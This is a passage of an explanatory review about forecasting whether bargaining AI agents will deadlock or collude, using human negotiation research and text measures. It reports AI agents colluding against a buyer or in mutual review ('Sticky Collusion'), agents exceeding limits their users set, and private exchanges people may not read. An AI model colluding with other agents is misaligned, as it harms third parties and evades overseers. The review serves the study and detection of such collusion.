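# Predicting Collusion and Deadlock Between Bargaining AI Agents From Their Opening Exchanges

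## Collusion, deadlock and the idea of an early signal

Companies and individuals have begun to let AI agents bargain for them. These agents are programs that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An agent receives private instructions from the party it represents, exchanges written messages and offers with the other side, and in many set-ups can close the deal itself. When both sides use agents, the whole negotiation is text that two programs write to each other.

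Bargaining between AI agents can fail in two opposite ways. The agents may deadlock, reaching no deal although one was available, or collude, reaching an understanding that benefits them both and harms someone outside the conversation. It is often too late to step in once either result is visible. An early signal would be a feature of the opening exchange, meaning the first few messages and offers, that helps an observer predict the outcome. Whether such signals exist for AI agents is an open question, partly because the outcomes are hard to define exactly.

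### How two agents bargain in text

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran a week-long classified market for 69 of its employees. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what price and in what negotiating style, and the answers went into the standing instructions for that person's agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled on the company's chat system and closed deals without human approval. One agent asked around $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike. The buyer's agent brought up the tyres and a faulty latch and offered $55, the seller's agent proposed $65, and the buyer's agent accepted. The exchange took four messages, including the first price and the acceptance. In the run where employees exchanged the real goods, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

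Researchers usually impose tighter rules. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a buyer and a seller take turns negotiating a single price for a limited number of rounds. On its turn, the agent being tested offers a price, accepts or rejects, and adds a message in ordinary language. It faces a scripted simulator instead of a second language model, so that the researchers can trace a failure to the agent. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) has language models on both sides write an entire catering contract in free text. After each message, the talks continue, end in a contract or end in disagreement, which is final.

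An exchange between agents counts as bargaining only if they can actually walk away. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 entrants wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The organisers combined each entry with a standard text that told the agent, among other things, that it could leave without a deal.

In commerce, AI bargaining agents seem to face people more often than other agents. Vaccaro and colleagues date Walmart's use of software from the vendor Pactum to 2022, for supplier contracts too numerous for staff to renegotiate one by one. According to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025), Walmart lets AI settle replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, and the chip maker AMD uses a tool from the firm Luminance to mark up non-disclosure agreements.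 At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert still approves the final agreement. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used partly autonomous systems for maintenance and operations contracts. Pactum claims more than 50 large corporate clients and advertises that suppliers find its software easy to deal with, which suggests that the suppliers are represented by people. Vaccaro and colleagues also mention AI agents that negotiate legal contracts with each other, but most of what is known about bargaining between AI agents comes from experiments.

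### Deadlock, and when no deal is the right result

A deadlock, or impasse, is a negotiation that ends or runs out of turns without agreement. Whether it is a failure depends on the parties' reservation values, the worst terms each would accept over no deal.

Suppose a seller needs at least 80 for a machine and a buyer will pay at most 100. Any price between those figures leaves both better off. At 90 each gains 10, and at 98 the seller gains 18 and the buyer 2. Negotiation researchers call this range the zone of possible agreement. If the two agents part without a deal, they lose a joint gain of 20, and the deadlock is a missed agreement. If the buyer's limit is 70 instead, no price suits both sides, and an agent is right to end the talks.

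Zhang and colleagues test agents both with and without a zone of possible agreement, and measure separately how often they close a deal in each case. When no zone exists, a high rate is a fault. Agents can make this mistake, since they do not always keep within the limits their users set, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. A signed contract may also fail to benefit both sides. In one of Sajja and Zimmermann's most unpredictable environments, only 3 of 9 pairings of models negotiated contracts that did.

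This complicates prediction because someone who reads only the messages can see that talks broke down, but cannot tell a missed agreement from a correct refusal without knowing both reservation values, which bargainers have good reason to hide. Experimenters know the values because they assign them. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), for example, the seller's minimum is $225,000 and the buyer's maximum is $235,000. A marketplace may also know them. MIT IDE's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* describes a student-built market where an algorithm compares the two sides on price, quantity, timing, location and quality, and opens a negotiation only if they overlap. If the matching is correct, every deadlock in that market is a missed agreement.

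Deadlock is much more common in some experiments than in others. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, pairs of AI agents agreed 98.4% of the time when the buyer made the first proposal and 99.4% when the seller did, after about three rounds on average. Always predicting a deal would be right in nearly every case there, but it wouldn't identify the few pairs that deadlock. Because the talks were so short, an opening of two rounds would also cover most of the negotiation. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports behaviour that might explain such high agreement rates. In its three-player trading game, AI agents using models from 2024 made generous proposals that other AI agents usually accepted, whereas human players rejected more of each other's offers.

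Elsewhere impasse is common, and a predictor trained on pooled dialogues could score well merely by recognising which models were talking. In *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026), 53 of the 72 dialogues in which compliance with the communication protocol was low ended in impasse, against 93 of the 212 in which it was high. Low compliance is not necessarily a warning sign, because the high-compliance figure combines dialogues between models from different vendors, which mostly deadlocked, with dialogues between two copies of one model, which mostly ran out of turns.

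### Collusion, and why it resembles cooperation

Collusion is coordination, at the expense of a third party, between agents that are meant to compete with or check each other. For example, suppose two sellers each have costs of 80 and one buyer will pay up to 100. If the sellers undercut each other, the price falls towards 80 and the buyer keeps most of the difference of 20. If both hold their price at 98, whoever makes the sale earns 18 and the buyer keeps 2.

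Collusion is explicit when the sellers' agents openly agree to it, as when one proposes quoting 98 and the other consents. It is tacit when it arises without a stated agreement. For example, each agent may find that its price cuts provoke cuts in return, and stop making them.

Agents can also collude on things other than prices. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), two agents submit verdicts on each other's work, and the rules require each to base its verdict on the partner's complete log. They collude by agreeing to accept each other's work, which harms whoever relies on the verdicts. To classify how the collusion began, *Sticky Collusion* used a language model to read the messages that preceded the verdicts. Messages counted as an agreement only if one agent committed to accept and the other made the same commitment in reply, or if one proposed an acceptance rule for both and the other explicitly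 agreed. An unanswered proposal did not count. This distinction is useful for forecasting, because a proposal that has not yet been answered might be an early signal.

The sellers' pact has the same structure as the sale of the machine. In both, two agents exchange proposals, perhaps concede a little, and settle on terms that leave each better off. Only the roles and the person who pays are different. An opening line such as "let's find something that works for both of us" is promising when a buyer's agent writes it to a seller's, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that agents with warmer instructions closed deals more often. Between the agents of competing sellers, the same line is suspicious. A monitor that scored friendliness without accounting for the speakers' roles would confuse collusion with ordinary dealmaking.

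Honest coordination among agents with the same role can also look very much like collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) has groups of agents discuss a decision for four rounds and then vote, with a hidden subset colluding in some groups. For comparison, it includes agents that coordinate honestly in a private channel, agents that refuse instructions to collude, and agents that openly state a preference. A detector that reacted to any coordination would also flag the agents that coordinate honestly. An outsider may also have no messages to read. An article at PYMNTS contrasts collusion among sellers' pricing algorithms, which leaves public prices for agencies to audit, with AI agents that bargain in private, unrecorded exchanges, possibly in a form that people cannot read.

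### Forecasting from the first k turns

Let $Y = 1$ if a negotiation ends in the outcome of interest, say a missed agreement, and $Y = 0$ if it does not. Let $m_1, \ldots, m_k$ be the first $k$ turns, and let $c$ be whatever the forecaster knows beforehand, such as the agents' roles. The task is to estimate

$$P(Y = 1 \mid m_1, \ldots, m_k, c)$$

with $k$ chosen in advance and small enough that the outcome is still open. What goes into $c$ matters as much as the size of $k$. A marketplace might know both reservation values and a regulator neither, and the same opening would then support different forecasts.

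Detecting collusion under way is usually easier than forecasting it. A monitor can follow the conversation and raise an alarm at any turn where its estimate of collusion passes a threshold, which may be after the agents have openly agreed to collude. A judge of finished transcripts can read every message. Success at either task is little evidence of an ability to forecast, because the message that revealed the collusion may have come after turn $k$. Psychologists have tried forecasting the outcomes of negotiations between people, using "thin slices" of the first minutes.

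Researchers often compare forecasters by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two negotiations that later deadlocked received scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three that closed received 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The deadlock has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one deadlock and one deal, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The forecaster that always predicts a deal also gets 0.5, although it was right almost every time in the supply-chain study.

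An operator who must act on alarms will care more about recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is the share of true cases the alarm catches when it is set to go off in, say, 1% of innocent cases. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can have low recall at that setting if a few innocent cases score higher than most of the true ones. When collusion is rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate may produce more false alarms than true ones.

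Where the outcome is a number, such as a final price, the usual measure is variance explained:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared forecast errors}}{\text{sum of squared deviations from the average}}$$

*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) found that early price anchors explain a majority of the variance in the final deal between two haggling models. The share of variance explained is 0 for a forecaster who always guesses the average and 1 for one who is always exactly right. Explaining half of the variance reduces the typical error by only about 30%, because the typical error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variance. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, also found that opening anchors shaped their agents' final agreements more than the parties' actual priorities did. Both results make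 it plausible that openings carry information, but they concern the terms of a deal, while forecasting deadlock requires predicting whether the agents will reach a deal at all.

*Exploring Early Prediction of Buyer-Seller Negotiation Outcomes* (Chawla, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) is the closest published attempt at the forecasting task, though it used human bargainers. Its models received the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of written chats in which people negotiated over goods such as bikes, phones and furniture. The best model predicted the final price to within 10% in 67.2% of cases from the first fifth of the dialogue, and in 89.5% from the full text. A simple rule that applied the average ratio of agreed to listed price reached 56.7%. Language features added little in the first fifth, where the same model reached 65.8% using only the product category, the buyer's target and the latest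 prices quoted.

Chawla and colleagues removed the dialogues that ended without agreement, so their models never had to predict deadlock, the outcome that matters most here. The first fifth of a dialogue also can be identified only after the dialogue ends. The dialogues averaged 9.2 turns, so the first fifth is about two turns, but a live forecaster would have to make a prediction at turn two without knowing whether three more turns would follow or thirty.

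Repeated literature searches, up to October 2026, found no published study that uses the opening turns of bargaining between AI agents to predict later deadlock or collusion.

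## What the first minutes of human negotiations predict

Psychologists call a brief sample of behaviour, usually no more than five minutes long, a "thin slice" when an observer uses it to judge a person or predict what will happen to them. In a 1993 experiment, Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal showed college students silent 30-second videos of instructors teaching. The students' ratings of these strangers had a correlation of 0.76 with the end-of-semester ratings from the instructors' own classes. In 1992, Ambady and Rosenthal had reviewed many such studies and found an average correlation of 0.39 between judgements and outcomes. Curhan and Pentland (2007) cite both results in *Thin Slices of Negotiation* as background to their own study of bargaining.

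A correlation of 0.39 means the judgements explain about 15% of the variance in the outcome. For a yes-or-no prediction, it is roughly equivalent to being right 70% of the time, but only if both answers are equally common. The 70% figure is therefore a poor guide to how accurately deadlocks can be predicted where they are rare.

A thin slice also doesn't have to come from the start of an encounter. In *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions*, Carney, Colvin and Hall had 334 judges rate the emotions, personality and intelligence of 30 students from videos of five-minute conversations between strangers. The judges were more accurate when their clips came from later in the conversation. Carney and colleagues had expected this, because strangers are awkward at first and act more like themselves once they settle in. But when married couples argue, the start seems to be the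 most predictive part, according to Curhan and Pentland, and Carrère and Gottman used the emotions in the first three minutes to predict how marriages would fare over six years. How useful the opening is seems to depend on what the observer wants to know.

### Five minutes of a job negotiation

Curhan and Pentland recruited 112 first-year business students and paired them at random with someone of the same sex. In each pair, one student played a middle manager seeking a transfer to another division, and the other played the vice president who could authorise it. They had to settle eight terms of employment, each with five options. Each option was worth a number of points to each side, and students could see only their own points.

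On salary and starting date, one side's gain was the other's loss. On job assignment and company car, both sides wanted the same thing. The other four terms allowed trades. For example, the signing bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the manager and 1,600 to the vice president, while holidays were worth up to 1,600 to the manager and 4,000 to the vice president. If the pair chose the middle option on both terms, each side got a total of 2,800 points from them. If the manager took the largest bonus and the fewest days off, each got 4,000.

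The experimenters told the students to earn as many points as they could for themselves, and promised to pay one randomly chosen pair according to its score. The students negotiated face to face for up to 45 minutes. Curhan and Pentland chose to analyse the first five minutes of each recording, partly because that window would include some negotiation as well as small talk. Software calculated four features for each speaker from those five minutes.

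Activity is the share of the five minutes that a person spent speaking. The software measured it with a hidden Markov model, which infers a hidden state from a noisy signal. The model separated voiced sound from everything else, then grouped the voiced sound into stretches of speech. Students in each role spoke 44% of the time on average.

Engagement is the influence one person has on when the other speaks. Let $s^A_t$ be 1 if person A is speaking at moment $t$ and 0 if not, and define $s^B_t$ in the same way for person B. The software estimated B's engagement from

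$$P(s^A_t \mid s^B_{t-1})$$

which is the probability of A's current state given what B was doing just before. Two people who nearly talk over each other both score high, while long pauses lower the score.

Emphasis is variation in volume and pitch. The software measured the energy $E$ and frequency $f$ of each voiced segment, divided the standard deviation of each by its mean, and added the results:

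$$\text{emphasis} = \frac{\sigma_E}{\mu_E} + \frac{\sigma_f}{\mu_f}$$

A voice that ranges from a whisper to a shout has high emphasis.

Mirroring is the number of a person's utterances shorter than one second that the other person answered with another that short, such as an "OK?" followed by an "OK!" Curhan and Pentland used these exchanges as a rough stand-in for mimicry. The two partners' scores had a correlation of 0.96, so mirroring describes the pair more than either person. No human listener checked whether any of the four measures captured what its name suggests.

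Together, the features explained 30% of the variance in individual points across the 50 pairs in the analysis, with 36% for managers and 23% for vice presidents. The model also included sex and role, which may account for part of the overall 30%. Managers scored about 4,200 points on average, with a standard deviation of a little over 2,000. Explaining 36% of the variance would reduce the typical error in guessing a manager's score by a fifth, to about 1,700 points.

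The table shows how each feature relates to the speaker's own points. A value of 0.32 means that an increase of one standard deviation in the feature was associated with an increase of 0.32 standard deviations in points, with the other features held constant.

| Feature | Middle managers | Vice presidents |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | −0.20 (not significant) | 0.32 |
| Engagement | −0.28 (not significant) | 0.13 (not significant) |
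| Emphasis | −0.28 (both roles pooled) | −0.28 (both roles pooled) |
| Mirroring | 0.30 | −0.08 (not significant) |

Speaking more was associated with better results only for vice presidents, and mirroring only for managers. In both roles, students whose voices varied more did worse and their counterparts did better. Curhan and Pentland suggest that an emotional voice may reveal how badly someone wants the deal.

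The researchers attribute the differences between roles to status, though they did not check whether the students felt any difference in status. The roles also had different points schedules, and vice presidents outscored managers by more than 1,000 points on average. Whatever the explanation, the same behaviour meant something different in each role, and a forecaster who didn't know the roles would misread it.

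### How far the result reaches

Curhan and Pentland, who call their study exploratory, report no test on new negotiations. They fitted their model to 50 pairs and measured its accuracy on the same 50, which tends to overstate a model's accuracy. They note that their results are equivalent to correlations of 0.60 for managers and 0.48 for vice presidents, well above the 0.39 average in earlier research. However, the predictions in that research mostly came from people who had to guess the outcomes. Curhan and Pentland fitted their regression to known outcomes, so the comparison favours it.

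An earlier version of the study, a 2005 manuscript by Curhan, Pentland and colleagues also titled *Thin slices of negotiation*, gives some idea of how much the results depend on the analysis. It used the same experiment but excluded more pairs, leaving 46. Curhan and colleagues chose features by stepwise regression, which adds and removes features depending on whether they pass a significance test. The selected features explained 30% of the variance in managers' points and 27% in vice presidents' points. Emphasis and mirroring were related to managers' results in the same way as in the published article, which is mildly reassuring, although the two analyses share most of their data.

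In the 2005 version, the vice president's mirroring also explained 9% of the variance in joint points, the sum of the two students' scores. In the published analysis, the features explained none of it. When eight features are tested at a 5% significance threshold, at least one would pass by luck about a third of the time if they were independent, and somewhat less often if they overlap as much as these did. The researchers also changed their prediction about emphasis. In 2005 they said that a varied voice might help or hurt. The 2007 article includes only the hypothesis that it hurts, which they had already found in the earlier analysis.

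The students' voices in the first five minutes helped predict how each pair divided the points, but not how many points the pair earned in total. The lack of a result for total points matters most for predicting deadlock, because the nearest equivalent to a missed agreement in this experiment is a pair that overlooks good trades and ends with a low joint score. Curhan and Pentland think the selfish instructions may explain this lack of a result, and that a more cooperative task might produce different effects.

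Curhan and Pentland also removed four pairs that failed to reach an agreement within the bargaining zone. This is common practice in negotiation research, and four cases would have been too few to learn much from. But they suggest that such software could help negotiators decide whether to persist or give up, which would require it to recognise talks that are going to fail. They never tested whether it could. The experiment doesn't bear on collusion either, because the exercise had no third party who could lose from an understanding between the two students.

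The software also measured only how the students spoke, not what they said, even though they were free to make offers from the first minute. Curhan and Pentland cite evidence that people who feel powerful are more likely to make the first offer and gain from it. The students' way of speaking may therefore have predicted the result partly because it was correlated with their offers. A fairer test would measure how much adding vocal features improves a forecast based on the offers alone, much as Chawla and colleagues did for the language of written chats.

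### Talking time, questions and silent clips

A larger study found some of the same patterns, though not in the opening minutes. *Zooming Out on Bargaining Tables* (Di Stasi, Templeton and Quoidbach, 2024) analysed 239 recorded online negotiations involving 380 people, using 16 measures of seven aspects of conversation: speaking time, turn length, pauses, speech rate, interruptions, response time and "backchannels", short sounds such as "mmhmm" that show the listener is paying attention. For turn length, for example, the measures included the typical length, how much it varied, and how closely it followed the other speaker's.

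The participants were business students who negotiated over Zoom in two simulations, according to *The conversation dynamics that can make or break a deal*, a summary from Esade, the business school where two of the researchers worked. In one simulation, a newspaper's executive editor and advertising manager decided how to spend a million dollars. In the other, a recruiter and a successful job candidate settled the terms of employment. Afterwards, each pair filled in a contract with the agreed terms, and each person privately recorded how they felt about the process and their counterpart.

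People who spoke more, spoke faster and paused less tended to get better deals. Speaking time was the strongest predictor of a better deal. People were better liked if they interrupted less and their turns varied more in length from one to the next. Interruptions did the most damage to the relationship and brought no economic benefit.

Di Stasi and colleagues measured these features over the whole conversation, which averaged about 161 turns, so the results are hard to use for forecasting. Someone who is already winning may talk more because they have less to worry about, in which case talking time would be a consequence of the outcome and might not show up early. Esade mentions the possibility that talkative negotiators are better prepared, which could show from the first minute. The study can't separate these two explanations. Its findings concern how good the deals were and how much people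 liked each other. They do not show which negotiations would break down, although the abstract concludes that conversation dynamics "could make or break deals".

*Asking Open-Ended Questions Increase Personal Gains in Negotiations*, a conference abstract by Di Stasi and Quoidbach (2022), reports that people who asked more open-ended questions tended to get better deals. These questions drew answers twice as long as those that followed closed questions or statements, so they gave the other side more of the talking time. This is also slightly at odds with the advantage of talking more. The abstract also describes 239 negotiations, probably the same ones.

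Something similar may have happened in the job negotiation. Vice presidents did better when the managers talked more (coefficient 0.36), and Curhan and colleagues observed that some vice presidents took charge by questioning the manager. If those questions were why the vice presidents did better, the managers' extra talking was only a by-product. Questions are also easier to study in AI agents than pitch or pauses, because they appear in a written transcript.

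Human judges can detect some signs of the outcome from even less material. In *The Quick Win*, a dissertation supervised by Ambady, Todgham (2013) showed people silent 20-second clips of a role-played negotiation. The viewers rated how likely each negotiator was to win, along with traits that might help the negotiator (dominance, intelligence and skill at solving social problems) or the other side (warmth). For negotiators in the high-power role, ratings of likely success, dominance, intelligence and social problem-solving all predicted the actual outcome. For those in the low-power role, only dominance did, so the useful ratings depended on the role, as the useful vocal features did.

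Warmth did not predict the outcome for either role. This is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that warmer AI agents closed more deals, because a friendly negotiator might avoid deadlock and still accept poor terms.

Todgham also found that negotiators' offer tactics, specifically whether they made their offers one after another or simultaneously, explained part of the link between looking intelligent or socially skilled and the final result. The judges watched silent clips, so they could not hear the offers. Someone reading a transcript would see the offers directly and might recover part of what the judges had picked up from the clips.

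## Measuring an opening exchange that is only text

Curhan and Pentland calculated activity, engagement, emphasis and mirroring from sound recordings. AI agents that bargain in writing leave only a transcript, so similar signals need substitutes measured from the text, and some of these are much better than others.

Activity is the easiest speech measure to replace, since an agent's share of the words can stand for a speaker's share of the talking time. But agents that alternate send equal numbers of messages, so the share depends entirely on message length. Length depends partly on the underlying model and partly on its instructions, so an agent told to be brief would look inactive even if it were steering the talks.

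Curhan and Pentland defined engagement as the influence one person had on when the other spoke. If agents alternate strictly, agent A always writes message $t$ when agent B wrote message $t-1$, so the probability in their formula is 1 in every negotiation and can't distinguish one negotiation from another. Who asks and who answers can still vary. A program can count question marks, but "Would you take 90?" is an offer, and deciding whether a reply answers a question takes some understanding of both messages.

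Language style matching, the usual substitute for mirroring in text, compares how often two speakers use common words such as "the" and "you". It measures similar wording, whereas Curhan and Pentland measured mirroring by counting quick exchanges such as "OK?" and "OK!"

Vocal emphasis has no good equivalent in text. Chawla and colleagues counted exclamation marks and capital letters in written chats, and used ratings of how emotionally arousing words are. But Curhan and Pentland explained emphasis by suggesting that speakers may reveal, probably involuntarily, how badly they want the deal. Writers choose their punctuation, and an exclamation mark in a language model's message may reflect the model's training or instructions more than the stakes.

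Timing is mostly lost too. An agent that has to wait for a complete message can't interrupt or talk over the other side, and the gap before its reply depends on the length of the reply, the hardware and how busy the service is. Between people, silence can be informative. In *Language of Bargaining* (Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues, 2023), pairs haggled over a house, either by talking or by typing only prices. Turns averaged 28.9 seconds when people typed prices and 12.5 seconds when they talked, a difference the researchers attribute to silent strategising. A model that reasons before it replies may also take longer over a hard decision, so its delays might still be informative. If the operator keeps a record of the reasoning, its length would be a cleaner measure than the delay.

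### Language style matching

Style matching uses function words, such as articles, pronouns and prepositions, which depend less on the topic than nouns and verbs do. For one class of function words, let $a$ and $b$ be the percentages of each speaker's words that belong to it. The score is

$$1 - \frac{|a - b|}{a + b + 0.0001}$$

where the 0.0001 avoids a division by zero when neither speaker uses the class. If articles make up 8% of one agent's words and 6% of the other's, the score for articles is $1 - 2/14.0001$, or about 0.857. The overall score is the average across classes. A common version has nine: personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, articles, conjunctions, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, common adverbs, negations and quantifiers such as "few" or "much".

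*Choose Your Words Wisely to Win a Negotiation* (Krakovsky, 2013) illustrates the idea with two car sellers who refuse to lower their price. One tells the buyer that he will have to match her price, echoing his use of "I" and "you". The other says only that the price is the price, using no personal pronouns. The refusals mean the same thing, but only the first matches the buyer's style.

The score is unreliable for very short texts, which is a serious problem for an opening of two or three messages. If each agent has written 25 words, and one used two articles and the other used one, the rates are 8% and 4% and the score for articles is 0.67. If the second agent had used no articles, the score would be almost 0. If neither agent used any quantifiers, they score a perfect 1 for quantifiers, although their only similarity is that they left them out. The formula is also symmetric, so it can't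 show which agent adapted to the other.

### Other ways to turn messages into numbers

Word-list programs supply the counts for style matching and many other text measures. The best known, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), has a dictionary of thousands of words sorted into dozens of categories, and calculates the share of a text's words in each category, regardless of context. Heddaya and colleagues found that buyers who used more "negative emotion" words early on tended to get lower prices, but their examples of such words include "lower" and "risk", which may be ordinary remarks about money in a house sale.

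A similar measure counts politeness markers, which include thanks, apologies, "please" and indirect requests such as "could you". An agent may write "thank you for your offer" before accepting or rejecting it. Developers train chat models to be courteous, so most openings between agents may contain such phrases, whatever happens later.

Speech-act labels record what a message does in the negotiation. Heddaya and colleagues had two trained students label every turn of the house negotiations as containing one or more of these acts:

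- a new offer, meaning a price nobody had mentioned before
- a repeat of an earlier offer
- a push, which urges the other side to move
- a comparison, for example with a cheaper house nearby
- an allowance, which is a concession on price
- the acceptance that ends the talks

Both students labelled 24 of the transcripts, and their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These labels reflect the substance of bargaining much more closely than word counts do, but they fit only the kind of talk they were designed for. For example, there is no label for one seller proposing to another that neither should cut prices. The rules in *Sticky Collusion* for what counts as a mutual commitment are, in effect, speech-act labels for collusion.

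A sentence embedding turns a message into a long list of numbers, so that messages with related meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

In *Language Use and Coalition Formation in Multiparty Negotiations*, Sagi and Diermeier (2017) used latent semantic analysis, an older technique related to embeddings, to track how similar the parties' language was throughout three-party talks. Such talks are more relevant to collusion than most negotiation exercises because two parties can reach a deal that excludes the third. However, embeddings mostly capture topic, so "I can accept 90" and "I can't accept 90" may have very similar embeddings even though only the first closes the deal.

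A researcher can also ask a language model to rate the opening, for example for warmth or willingness to compromise. The model can use context that a word list misses, but its ratings may change with the wording of the question, and someone has to check them against human ratings. The model should receive only the opening, because if it also sees that the talks collapsed, it may find warning signs in the first message that nobody would have noticed at the time. A more direct approach is to use a language model's hidden states as features instead of ratings.

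### Copying the other side

Measuring early wording is useful only if it is related to outcomes. Most of the human evidence concerns imitation, starting with imitation of gestures. In *Chameleons bake bigger pies and take bigger pieces*, Maddux, Mullen and Galinsky (2008) told some business students to subtly copy their counterpart's mannerisms, for example by leaning back when the other person did. Every pair reached agreement in a job negotiation with eight issues, but pairs with a mimic earned about 12,500 of a possible 13,200 points together, compared with 11,700 for other pairs.

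Their second experiment is one of the few that bear on missed agreements. A buyer could pay at most $500,000 for a petrol station and the seller needed at least $553,000, so no price suited both. But the seller planned to sail around the world and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers. A lower price plus a job would satisfy both, if the seller was willing to talk about the trip. Ten of the 15 pairs in which the buyer copied the seller found such a deal, compared with 2 of the 16 other pairs.

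Sellers also had more trust in buyers who copied them, and Maddux and colleagues argue that this trust produced the deals. But they measured trust after the negotiation, when a successful deal could itself have raised it. Some of the failures were pairs that agreed on a price outside someone's limit, so not all failures were deadlocks. In a further study of 56 pairs who bargained over a single issue with no room for trade-offs, mimicry had no significant effect. If mimicry works by getting people to reveal their interests, it may be of little use when they only have a price to settle.

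Swaab, Maddux and Sinaceur (2011), in *Early words that work*, tested the idea in text chat. They gave 33 pairs of business students in Thailand a similar job negotiation. They told some recruiters to copy the candidate's language, including emoticons, jargon and abbreviations, only in the first ten minutes, and others to do so only in the last ten. Early copiers earned 6,182 points on average, late copiers 4,345, and recruiters with no such instruction 4,691. With only 11 pairs in each group, the advantage of early copying over no copying narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The early copiers also reported nearly as much copying in the last ten minutes as in the first ten, so timing may not have made the difference.

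A second experiment, with 24 Dutch and American pairs, had better records. Coders counted each time a recruiter reused the candidate's words, as when "Is this a good time to talk?" drew the reply "This is a great time to talk". Early copiers did this about three times in the first ten minutes, and late copiers about once. Early copiers again earned more points (6,183 against 4,758), although this experiment had no group without instructions to copy. Copying in the first ten minutes correlated at 0.64 with the recruiter's points and −0.54 with the candidate's. Reusing positive words such as "great" seemed to matter most.

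These correlations combine recruiters told to copy early with recruiters told to copy late, so they partly reflect the instructions and do not show how well spontaneous copying would predict outcomes. In the second experiment, the pairs' combined points were about the same in both groups (11,050 and 11,300), so early copying changed how the points were split but had little effect on the total. Curhan and Pentland found the same in their published analysis of voices. Neither chat experiment examined deadlock.

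Ireland and Henderson (2014), in *Language Style Matching, Engagement, and Impasse in Negotiations*, analysed 64 pairs who had 20 minutes on instant messenger to settle four issues, with each person seeking only their own gain. Pairs whose language styles matched more closely over the whole negotiation were more likely to reach an impasse, the opposite of what the mimicry studies might suggest. These pairs were also more socially engaged and less focused on the task.

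According to Krakovsky, the participants were students planning an imaginary business trip, and the experimenters had given them opposite preferences, such as flying or driving. Reviewers at three journals suspected that the well-matched pairs had liked each other and spent the time chatting, but questionnaires showed that those pairs did not particularly like each other. Ireland later counted words related to the task, such as "car" and "hotel", and found that pairs who used more of them matched less and agreed more often. This is weaker support than it may seem, because she thought of the analysis years after collecting the first results, and because pairs who are close to a deal have more reason to write about hotels.

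*Linguistic style matching and negotiation outcome* (2008), a study of nine police hostage negotiations, suggests the opposite. The successful negotiations had higher style matching overall, and matching fluctuated sharply in the unsuccessful ones. Nine cases are very few, but the two findings could both be right if matching reflects how closely people attend to each other rather than whether they get along. Krakovsky reports that the psychologist James Pennebaker came to this view and then tested it on the Watergate tapes, where matching was about as high in hostile conversations as in friendly ones.

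A high score therefore has no fixed meaning for a forecaster. The link between matching and impasse in the travel negotiations also comes from whole conversations. Matching in the early part of a conversation, but not the late part, predicted more positive and socially attuned interactions. A forecaster who sees close matching in the first few messages might then expect a pleasant conversation but still not know whether it will lead to a deal.

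### Forecasts from part of a conversation

Two studies of human negotiators directly tested how much the wording of an incomplete conversation helps predict the outcome. Chawla and colleagues forecast sale prices using models with and without about 300 language features. The table shows how often each model's forecast came within 10% of the final price.

| Share of dialogue seen | Product and prices only | With language features |
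|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65.8% | 67.2% |
| 40% | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| 60% | 74.8% | 75.3% |
| 80% | 86.0% | 88.8% |
| 100% | 87.6% | 89.5% |

The gain from language in the first fifth of a dialogue amounts to about nine of the 630 test dialogues. But the language features also raised the average error of the early forecasts from $126 to $133. Most of the improvement over time seems to come from the prices people mention.

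In one dialogue, for example, the buyer hoped to pay $150 for a bicycle listed at $300. While the two people discussed its age and condition, a version of the forecaster built on the language model BERT predicted a final price of about $226. Then the buyer offered $150, the seller asked for $225, and the forecast dropped to $197. They settled on $200.

Chawla and colleagues left out the dialogues that ended without agreement. These made up about a quarter of the collection, so someone could use the same data to forecast deadlock.

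Heddaya and colleagues analysed 178 spoken negotiations over a house worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller, the same values that *LLM Rationalis?* used with language models. They predicted whether the price would end up above or below $230,000, excluding negotiations that ended at exactly that price or without a deal, which left 119. They gave their models the first 10% of each conversation, then 20%, and so on up to the whole, and replaced every number with a placeholder so that the models could use only the wording.

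The wording contained some information, but not much. The best result was 63.1%, from the word-list categories, and the individual words reached 58.9%. Accuracy did not clearly improve as the models were given more of the conversation, but it rose steadily when they were given the offers instead. With 119 cases, the margin of error around 63.1% is roughly nine points either way, and picking the best of several methods inflates the figure.

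Sellers who asked questions near the start tended to get higher prices, and this was the most useful early feature. It resembles Di Stasi and Quoidbach's finding about open-ended questions. Buyers who gave short acknowledgements such as "mhm" and "yep" early on tended to pay more. Heddaya and colleagues describe these patterns as exploratory. They also trained a model on the written chats that Chawla and colleagues had used and tested it on the house negotiations. Its accuracy was at most 54%, compared with 60% for a similar model trained on the house negotiations. Wording signals transferred poorly between these two groups of people haggling over prices, so there is little reason to expect them to transfer from people to AI agents.

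Talking may still have affected whether people reached a deal. About 3% of the spoken negotiations failed, compared with 10% of those where people could only type prices. But that 3% is only about five negotiations, far too few to learn what their openings had in common.

### When both sides are language models

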